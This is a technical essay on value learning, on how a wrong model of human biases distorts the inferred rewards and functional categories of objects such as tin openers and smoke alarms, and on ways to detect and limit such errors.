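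A small change in inferred reward can also change an object's category. As the learner's assumed discount factor rises from 0.76 to 0.77, the smoke alarm's inferred benefit falls from 3.07 to 2.87. With a threshold of 3, the alarm is no longer classified as a safety device. A helper who compared the inferred benefit with the alarm's cost of 1 would keep testing it, but a helper who tested only the objects classified as safety devices would stop.

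Errors distort categories most when they affect some members more than others. In the myopia example, the inferred rewards still showed that all five safety devices did some good, but only two stayed in the category. A learner free to add categories could have split the devices further.

A wrong discount factor can also make a means look like an end. Suppose the loan described earlier, 90 now for 100 a step later, comes with picking up a key. The loan makes no difference to a person with a discount factor of 0.9, but a learner that assumes 0.85 will overestimate the value of picking up the key by 5.

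The same mistake can arise without the large sums that cancel out in that example. Suppose a patient person, with a discount factor of 0.95, fetches the key to a larder. Five steps later they will reach the food inside, which is worth 10, so fetching the key is worth 7.74 to them. A learner that is given the food's value but assumes a discount factor of 0.6 can attribute only 0.78 of this to the food, so it attributes the other 6.96 to having the key. The learner would correctly predict that the person fetches the key, but it would group keys with the things people want for their own sake. A helper relying on that category might collect keys to doors nobody needs to open.

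### Whether natural concepts are far enough apart

If minds draw their concepts from a discrete set, as Wentworth proposes, categories would be considerably less sensitive than rewards to wrong models of human bias. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he says that no natural concept is arbitrarily close to "tree" without being "tree", so pointing approximately at the concept is enough to identify it unambiguously. As evidence, he notes that people can work out what a word means from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among a huge number of nearly identical meanings.

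The margin argument also applies to whole concepts. If neighbouring concepts are at least a distance $D$ apart, a pointer that misses by less than $D/2$ is still closest to the right one. Whether this holds for functional categories depends on whether they are that far apart.

One commenter doubted that concepts are discrete. If a program picks the 100 colours that best reproduce a photograph of a dog, a slightly different dog or camera angle will produce a slightly different palette. The commenter suggested that concepts might shift in the same way with a mind's values and training. Wentworth replied with a picture of points in six clusters. Different algorithms draw the clusters' edges slightly differently, but they find six, three or two groups, and no number in between.

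Suppose that six tools are worth 3.0, 2.8, 2.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for opening tins, and that the learner draws the boundary at the widest gap, between 2.7 and 0.2. Errors of at most $e$ can narrow this gap by $2e$ and widen any other gap by $2e$. If $G$ is the widest gap and $g$ the next widest, the grouping is safe as long as

$$G - 2e > g + 2e, \quad\text{or}\quad e < \frac{G-g}{4}$$

Here $G$ is 2.5 and $g$ is 0.2, so the learner can misjudge every tool by up to 0.57 without changing the category. With a fixed threshold halfway across the gap, at 1.45, the errors can reach 1.25. But if a wrong $\beta$ halves all the values, only the best tool stays above 1.45, while the widest gap stays between the same two tools. Clusters in the data therefore give a category some of the stability that Wentworth has in mind.

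The learner looks for gaps between the values it has inferred, and those values depend on its human model. The five safety devices each have a true value of 10, far from a set of useless objects worth 0, but their inferred values are 6.3, 4.0, 2.5, 1.6 and 1.0. The widest gap is between the first two, so the learner would put the door lock in a category by itself. A wrong human model can spread a tight cluster into a continuum, even when the real objects fall into distinct groups.

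Another commenter argued that concepts serve particular tasks, and gave an example from American law. Landowners once owned everything above their land to an indefinite height, but after aeroplanes arrived, the law changed so that owners could not forbid flights overhead. Wentworth replied that a legal definition is only a box that people draw, often badly, around a natural concept. By the same reasoning, a fixed threshold for tin openers is such a box, and moving it does not change the underlying cluster. But a shopkeeper, a camper and a safety inspector might each have a good reason to put the box somewhere else, and it is hard to say what remains of a functional category without those reasons.

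There may also be many natural concepts that are close together. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees, and that the most natural concepts are those that efficient learning algorithms most strongly favour. This helps a learner choose between candidates, but it still allows many of them, and the closer together they are, the less error the learner can tolerate. "Tin opener", "opener" and "thing for getting at food" are all reasonable categories for the hooked blade. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a middle position, that people on different continents do form matching concepts, but that concepts also split, merge and change their boundaries when explanations improve. In a set of slides, Wentworth states the hypothesis as a claim about most human concepts, which leaves room for exceptions.

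### When goals determine the boundaries

*Abstractions are not Natural* objects to the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Two systems play a game on a six-by-six board of black and white squares. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square beneath it. System A scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. System B scores a point for every white square on the outer rim and every black square in the middle. Both systems have the same view of the board and the same limits on program length. The post predicts that A will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and that B will form "rim" and "middle".

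These two groupings are about as different as they could be. Eight of the 18 squares in each half belong to the middle, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim. The adjusted Rand index between the groupings is −0.03, about what chance would produce. If objects' categories depend on purposes, a learner that assumes the wrong purpose could group them just as wrongly, with nothing in the environment to correct it.

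A reply in the comments accepts that the hypothesis would be false if different goals led to different concepts, but only if this happened in systems with fairly general abilities. A narrow system may use a few natural concepts and ignore the rest. Another reply puts both players on the same board. A then has to learn about the rim to predict B's moves, because B's goals have become part of A's environment. Similarly, an observer who learns about tin openers by watching people has to learn what matters to those people's goals.

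However, A can learn B's concepts only by interpreting B's moves, which requires a model of how B plays. Suppose that B works row by row from the top and gives up after three rows, leaving the lower half in random colours. If A assumes that players never tire, it concludes that B doesn't care about the lower half. It infers three groups: ten squares that B wants white, eight that B wants black and 18 that don't matter. The adjusted Rand index between this grouping and B's real one is 0.22. The inferred reward is correct for half the board and zero for the rest, so a helper following it would still improve B's score. But the inferred categories include a boundary across the middle of the board that doesn't correspond to anything in B's goals.

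The post also reports Alex Altair's suggestion that small changes in a system's goals might change its concepts only slightly, and that only enormously different goals might produce very different concepts. If so, part of the hypothesis might still hold. A learner of functional categories needs a guarantee of this, because a slightly wrong human model typically gives the learner slightly wrong goals. The post's author knew of no work that had tried to establish such a guarantee.

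Another reason to keep usefulness separate from natural structure is that a cluster of similar objects may be a poor guide to what people do with them. A reader commenting on *Natural Latents* points out that all the parts of a gear rotate together, but that it is useful because pressing on one tooth turns the whole gear. Likewise, the many sounds that count as the word "stop" have something in common, but the word is useful because other people respond to it.

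### What the natural latents theorem guarantees

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Natural Latents* replaces the intuition about discreteness with a theorem. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have their own latent for explaining two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. It has three conditions:

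- Agreement on observables: both agents give the same probabilities to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Mediation: once an agent knows the value of their own latent, $X_1$ carries no further information about $X_2$.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to determine Alice's latent, and so is $X_2$ alone.

When agreement holds and both agents' latents satisfy mediation, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. The standard example of such a latent is the temperature of a gas. It can be measured from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, distant portions provide no further information about each other.

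Bob's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so it must contain everything they have in common. That includes Alice's latent, because either observation alone determines it. This condition is also necessary, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if each observation alone determines her latent.

The theorem also tolerates small errors:

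$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The left side is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Alice's latent $\Lambda_A$ for someone who knows Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$. The first error measures how far Bob's latent falls short of perfect mediation, and the second measures how uncertain Alice's latent remains after one observation. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, with a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, so the limit is about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a yes-or-no question with even odds.

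The same calculation works for the kitchen if each flip is a tin and the two sides are the opener and the knife, so that the side that comes up more often is the tool the household uses more. Learners that predict the household's choices equally well, and whose latents explain the connection between the two batches, will agree almost perfectly about which tool this is. But the functional category depends on which tool is better, and the theorem only guarantees agreement about which is used more. Once habit governs more than 43% of the choices, the most-used tool is no longer the better one, and every learner could agree on the wrong tool.

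Whether a wrong human model violates the conditions depends on how well it fits. If it predicts the wrong behaviour, agreement on observables fails. One of the paper's lemmas allows for a small mismatch by adding the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions to its limit on the error. But the divergence grows with every choice. Assuming a $\beta$ of 0.5 instead of 1 for the two tools, without refitting their values, adds about 0.1 bits per choice, or 100 bits over 1,000 tins. The limit is then useless, because the label contains at most 1 bit.

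Adjusting the values until the learner reproduces the behaviour restores agreement, but redundancy can then fail. A household that uses the knife for 56% of its tins might have a bad opener or an old habit, so even a very long record does not determine which tool is better. Mediation can also fail, for example if two households picked up the knife habit from the same cookery programme. The first household's choices then help to predict the second's, even for someone who knows exactly how good both tools are.

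*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) addresses imperfect agreement more generally. It represents each model of the world as a transducer, a machine that turns a stream of inputs into outputs while tracking an internal state. Models trained on slightly different data will behave slightly differently, so a useful theory of shared concepts has to cover that case. The paper notes that it is unclear how far different neural networks converge in practice.

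An object's capacity fits the theorem better than its purpose does. Two batches of test openings each show whether a blade can open tins, regardless of which tool people usually use, so the discreteness argument may well hold for this capacity. But inferring whether people want the blade for that job still requires a human model.

### The comparison for each bias

The fair comparison is still between the extra losses from acting on each result, and these are sometimes close. In the earlier food example, a helper following the pooled reward always fetches healthy food, even in the evening, and loses 0.69 on average. A helper who treats the two groups as interchangeable picks at random and loses 0.90.

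In the table, the effects on rewards come from theorems, simulations and worked examples, while the effects on boundaries come mostly from worked examples. The verdicts in the last column are derivations that nobody has tested.

| Error in the human model | Effect on inferred rewards | Effect on category boundaries | Which suffers more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong noise level ($\beta$) | Wrong size, right order | None when the rule compares objects with each other; a fixed threshold gains or loses members | Rewards, unless the threshold is fixed |
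| Unmodelled myopia | Late benefits shrink with every step of delay; no useful guarantee if rewards are unrestricted | The category splits by delay, and a means can look like an end | Categories when delays differ; rewards when delays are equal and the rule compares objects with each other |
| Unmodelled temptation | The order of two options can reverse | Self-imposed locks and website blockers lose their shared purpose | Categories, when the human model has no place for the purpose |
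| One goal assumed instead of several | Opposite preferences average out | Groups with different purposes merge | Categories, slightly, if the helper treats merged members as interchangeable |
| Unmodelled habit | The better tool's advantage shrinks, then reverses | No change until the old tool gets most of the choices, then the label flips | Rewards before the flip; both equally after it |
| Misuse mistaken for normal use | A makeshift tool seems better than it is if the learner has no record of the alternatives | The tool gains a spurious second function | Categories, when the inferred values still rank a proper tool higher |
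| Unnoticed functions | An overlooked object seems to have little value | The object drops out, sometimes whatever its margin | Categories, when the inferred value is positive but below the threshold; otherwise about equal |

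## How to detect a wrong human model and limit the damage

Researchers can catch many errors in a human model by checking its assumptions, whether different assumptions would change the categories, and how well the model predicts behaviour in new settings. But researchers can't fully separate what people want from how they fall short of it by looking at behaviour alone, so they have to add assumptions or other kinds of evidence.

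### Finding out what the learner assumes

An explicit planner's assumptions about people are easy to check, because the discount factor, $\beta$ and any biases are written in the code. A language model can also supply the human model, but its assumptions are not listed anywhere, so the researcher has to test it to find them. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses language models to estimate how likely each action would be for a person with given preferences, then applies Bayes' rule to infer the preferences from the observed actions.

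In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models from early 2024 to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. The test is well known but now mainly of historical interest. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to people's real choices.

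The models also ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person choosing liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings, because people also tend to assume that others are rational. Someone checking a learner's conclusions by eye could therefore easily miss the error.

Some later models make the same mistake. Techworld BD's *AI models overestimate human rationality in strategic games* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 played a game where players try to guess half the average of everyone's guesses. The models adjusted their guesses to how experienced their opponents were said to be. But ARY News' *AI models think humans are smarter than they actually are, study finds* reports that they still often guessed close to zero, which would win only against very logical opponents.

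*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, using responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. It compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further, for example to follow instructions. The further-trained versions predicted people less well in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These models' best guesses were also less accurate, so lowering $\beta$ to correct overconfidence would not be enough. Giving the models details such as a participant's age and education barely helped. A model fine-tuned on human experiments outperformed its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on new tasks. A base model, or one fine-tuned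 on human experiments, is therefore probably a better source for a human model than a chat assistant.

Many other studies test what language models choose themselves, which is weaker evidence about what they expect of people. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found that all 12 models they tested chose premium products more often when the purchase was framed as a treat, as people do. The theory they tested explains people's choices by saying that they give price less weight and quality more, but the models did this in only 26% of the combinations of model and framing. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like people but questions about beliefs more rationally, a difference that one overall score for human-likeness would hide.

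A language model may also infer a preference from behaviour that does not show one. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, and said that people prefer 12 units of one to 11 of the other. Anyone would choose the 12 units, whichever currency they liked, but the models went on to favour the currency that people had chosen. A learner of categories would make the same mistake if it concluded that knives are for opening tins because somebody preferred a knife to their bare hands.

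In the kitchen, the researcher could tell the language model how good each tool is and ask how often people would use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts people will use the opener for 99% of tins, but they actually use it for 88%. The prediction amounts to assuming a $\beta$ of 2.3 instead of 1. A learner that relied on such predictions would infer from the observed 88% that the opener is worth only 0.86 more than the knife, less than half the true difference of 1.99.

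### Rerunning the inference

The next check is to keep the recorded behaviour fixed, change the human model and list the objects whose labels change. The gem-and-key maze of Alanqary and colleagues comes closest to a published example, because the goal inferred from the same path differed between two human models.

An even more informative check is to work out how far the human model would have to change before each label flips. The table shows this for four objects from earlier examples, using the same membership rules. In the default model, people consider every option, have no habits and use a discount factor of 0.95.

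| Object | Behaviour | Label under the default model | Change that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opener | Chosen over the old knife for 44% of tins | Not the tin-opening tool | People choose from habit more than 12% of the time |
| Blade on the corkscrew | Chosen over the opener for 10% of tins | Not a tin opener | People overlook it at least 63% of the time |
| Smoke alarm | Worth 0.78 to the person today | Not a safety device | The discount factor is 0.76 or lower |
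| Door lock | Worth 6 to the person today | Safety device | No discount factor flips it |

A habit share above 12% is quite plausible for a household that opened its tins with a knife for years, so the opener's label is unreliable. Errors about patience can't change the door lock's label, because even a perfectly patient person who values the lock at 6 today must expect a benefit of 6.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. If the learner doubles $\beta$ to 2, the blade's inferred value is 0.90, below the threshold of 1. If it keeps $\beta$ at 1 and assumes that people overlook the blade 20% of the time, the value is 0.05. With both changes, the value is 1.03 and the learner includes the blade in the category.

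The results also depend on which human models the researcher thinks of trying. If none of them allows for temptation, the researcher will infer the wrong purpose for the lock on the biscuit tin every time, and its label will look secure.

### Predicting behaviour in new settings

The researcher can also simulate behaviour from the fitted model in a new setting and compare it with how people actually behave there. The setting has to be new because a wrong model can often reproduce the original choices exactly.

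In the smoke-alarm example, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers a benefit of 1.0 instead of 10. Suppose the household gets another alarm with the same cost and true benefit, but a delay of two steps instead of five. With $\beta = 1$, the learner predicts that the household will maintain it 48% of the time. They do so 93% of the time, because the benefit is now worth 3.6 to them after discounting. An error that changes with the delay suggests that the learner has misjudged how much people discount future benefits. If the predictions were right for the household but wrong for its guests, habit would be a more likely explanation.

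Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, use this kind of check on language models playing three games about shared resources. They infer each player's preferences together with several ways of falling short of the best choice. The probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\epsilon}{n} + (1-\epsilon)\left[w\,p_1(a \mid s) + (1-w)\,p_F(a \mid s)\right]$$

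where $\epsilon$ is the chance of a completely random action, $n$ is the number of available actions and $w$ is the chance of looking only one step ahead. The terms $p_1$ and $p_F$ are Boltzmann choice probabilities with one-step and full planning. Both include a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action, and $p_F$ includes a discount factor.

This model predicted unseen choices better than one that assumed optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game had some success in the others. Preferences inferred from standard economic choice tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. Abels and colleagues point out that different explanations can still fit the same behaviour. A small contribution to a common fund could mean that the player cares little about others, plans only one step ahead or discounts the future steeply.

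Even good predictions in new settings do not prove that the inferred values are right. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) compared eight ways of inferring rewards from simulated people in mazes. The best predictor got 72% of an optimal player's moves right after the walls had changed, but acting on its inferred rewards earned only about 3% of the possible reward. Acting on another method's rewards earned 98%, though that method predicted only 26% of the moves. The best predictor had learned its planner and its rewards together from scratch, so its rewards probably worked only with that planner.

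### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. It describes a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns the reward into behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. A learner sees only $\pi$. Any reward is compatible with the observed behaviour under some planner, because a planner could produce $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more environments may not help, because the planner can account for those too.

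A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. But some very simple explanations are absurd:

| Reward | Planner | Resulting category of tin openers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | Empty, if the threshold is above zero |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Whatever people reach for |
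| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Whatever people leave in the drawer |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | The true planner, aiming for as little reward as possible | The worst tools |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Given any explanation $(p,R)$ of the behaviour, a short program can run $p$ on $R$ to get $\pi$, and then build any of the first three absurd explanations from $\pi$. Therefore

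$$K(\text{absurd explanation}) \le K(p,R) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant. This is true even when $(p,R)$ is the simplest explanation possible, so the first three are all close to the minimum. The reversed explanation needs only two extra minus signs, which makes it about as simple as the true one. (One could invent a programming language in which the true explanation was the shortest, but that would require knowing it already.)

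The true explanation is probably more complex than the first three, because it has to describe people's biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Whatever a helper does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

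Categories contain less information than rewards, but inferring them mostly runs into the same problem. If any reward fits the behaviour, so does any assignment of objects to categories. The reversed explanation is a partial exception. If the learner draws the boundary at the widest gap between values, reversing the values leaves the same two groups of tools with their names swapped. The grouping would still have a perfect score of 1 on the adjusted Rand index, which ignores names, but a helper relying on the names would fetch the worst tool. Capacities do not have this problem, because whether a blade can cut open a tin does not depend on what anybody wants.

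The learner therefore needs assumptions about what counts as rational or which goals are likely, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Observation alone cannot establish them. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### Learning the biases along with the goals

Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how people plan. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption still permits the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the learner already knows what the person wants in some tasks or that the person plans fairly well.

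The simulated people either planned perfectly or had one of five biases, such as myopia or overconfidence, with and without random errors. The table shows the average percentage of the maximum reward that a helper would earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

| How the learner models planning | People without random errors | People with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning, calculated almost exactly | 96% | 48% |
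| Assumes perfect planning, imitated by a neural network | 87% | 47% |
| Assumes Boltzmann-rationality, imitated by a neural network | 75% | 85% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from perfect planning | 87% | 86% |
| Learns planner and rewards together from scratch | 3% | 3% |

Learning the planner was a good compromise when the learner did not know whether people made random errors. When people made none, the nearly exact calculation did best, even though it was wrong about five of the six types, because the neural networks' imprecision did more harm than the wrong assumption. Better networks may have narrowed the gap since 2019.

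The method fails when people have different biases in different tasks. For example, a household may use a knife to open tins out of habit but have no habit when opening bottles, because it has only ever owned one bottle opener. A learner that studied the household opening bottles would find no sign of habit, and could then conclude from its use of the knife on tins that the knife is the better tin opener.

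### Listing the likely mistakes

Another remedy is to include the mistakes people are likely to make in the learner's model of them. The model of Alanqary and colleagues allows for short-sighted plans, mistaken actions and brief confusion between similar goals. The researchers tested it in a game where players stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one recording, a player who wanted to spell "pear" stacked "paer" and then corrected it. Human observers recognised the word as soon as all four letters were in the stack, and stayed confident while the player fixed the mistake. If somebody picked up a corkscrew, put it back and took the opener, a category learner that allowed for such confusion would not treat the first choice as evidence about corkscrews.

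This remedy works only if the list includes the mistakes people actually make. The model also assumes that the true goal is among the options, and that the person and the observer understand the environment in the same way. It would therefore be wrong about the blade on the corkscrew if the person did not know the blade was there.

### Keeping every compatible answer

A learner can also keep every compatible set of values instead of choosing one, and label an object only if all the sets give it the same label. Kim and colleagues similarly keep every reward that fits their limits on people's mistakes. Suppose the researcher knows only that a household's discount factor is between 0.6 and 0.95. The door lock's benefit is then between 6.3 and 10, so the learner labels it a safety device. The smoke alarm's benefit is between 1.0 and 10, so the learner leaves it undecided.

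The remedy works only if the range includes the true value. If the household's discount factor is 0.5 and the researcher allows only 0.7 to 0.95, the inferred benefit of the alarm is between 0.4 and 1.9. The learner then confidently excludes the alarm, even though its true benefit is 10.

Some of the remaining answers may also be useless. In Kim and colleagues' method, a reward that is the same for every action always fits the limits, because no action can fall short of the best one. Unless the researcher rules out such rewards, the learner can never be sure that one tool is better than another.

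### Evidence beyond ordinary use

Researchers can sometimes intervene instead of just watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that a person with a certain kind of fixed bias can behave exactly like an unbiased person in a rescaled environment, however long an observer watches. If the bias depends on the person's beliefs, researchers can reveal it within a limited number of trials by making some of the person's attempts fail. This guarantee does not cover every bias.

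In the kitchen, a researcher could hide the old knife for a month and then return it. If the household keeps using the opener, its earlier preference for the knife was probably a habit. The test assumes that a month without the knife breaks the old habit without creating a new one. If people get used to the opener, they might keep using it even if the knife is better.

An object's design is evidence of what its maker intended, but only weak evidence of how people use it now. Instructions have the same limitation, though they can reveal purposes that are hard to infer from behaviour. A learner can find out what a smoke alarm is for from its manual, even if nobody ever tests the alarm. The learner has to assume that the text describes the object's uses honestly and fully. This assumption often fails for warnings, because makers may include them to avoid being sued. For example, a leaflet that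 forbids using a screwdriver as a lever does not show that screwdrivers are bad at lifting lids.

Asking people what they want relies on them knowing their goals and reporting them accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. One response is to give less weight to unreliable answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this when training language models on human judgements, by estimating how rational each person was likely to have been when judging. This amounts to using a different $\beta$ for each answer. It should help with careless answers but cannot reverse a bias that everyone shares. If the whole household dismisses smoke alarms as a nuisance, giving their answers less weight makes the learner less certain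 but does not correct its conclusion.

Corrections of misuse could be especially useful when habit biases behaviour, because the person making the correction may not share the habit. As an invented example, suppose the learner thinks the opener and the knife are equally likely to be the better tool for opening tins. A housemate who sees someone using the knife has a 30% chance of telling them to use the opener if the opener is better, but only a 2% chance if the knife is better. A single correction then raises the probability that the opener is better from 50% to 94%. This holds only if the housemate is commenting on how well the tools open tins, and not, for example, just trying to keep the knife sharp.

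Collecting such evidence for every object would take a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with the objects whose labels change most easily. In this house, the researcher should ask about the opener first and need not ask about the door lock.
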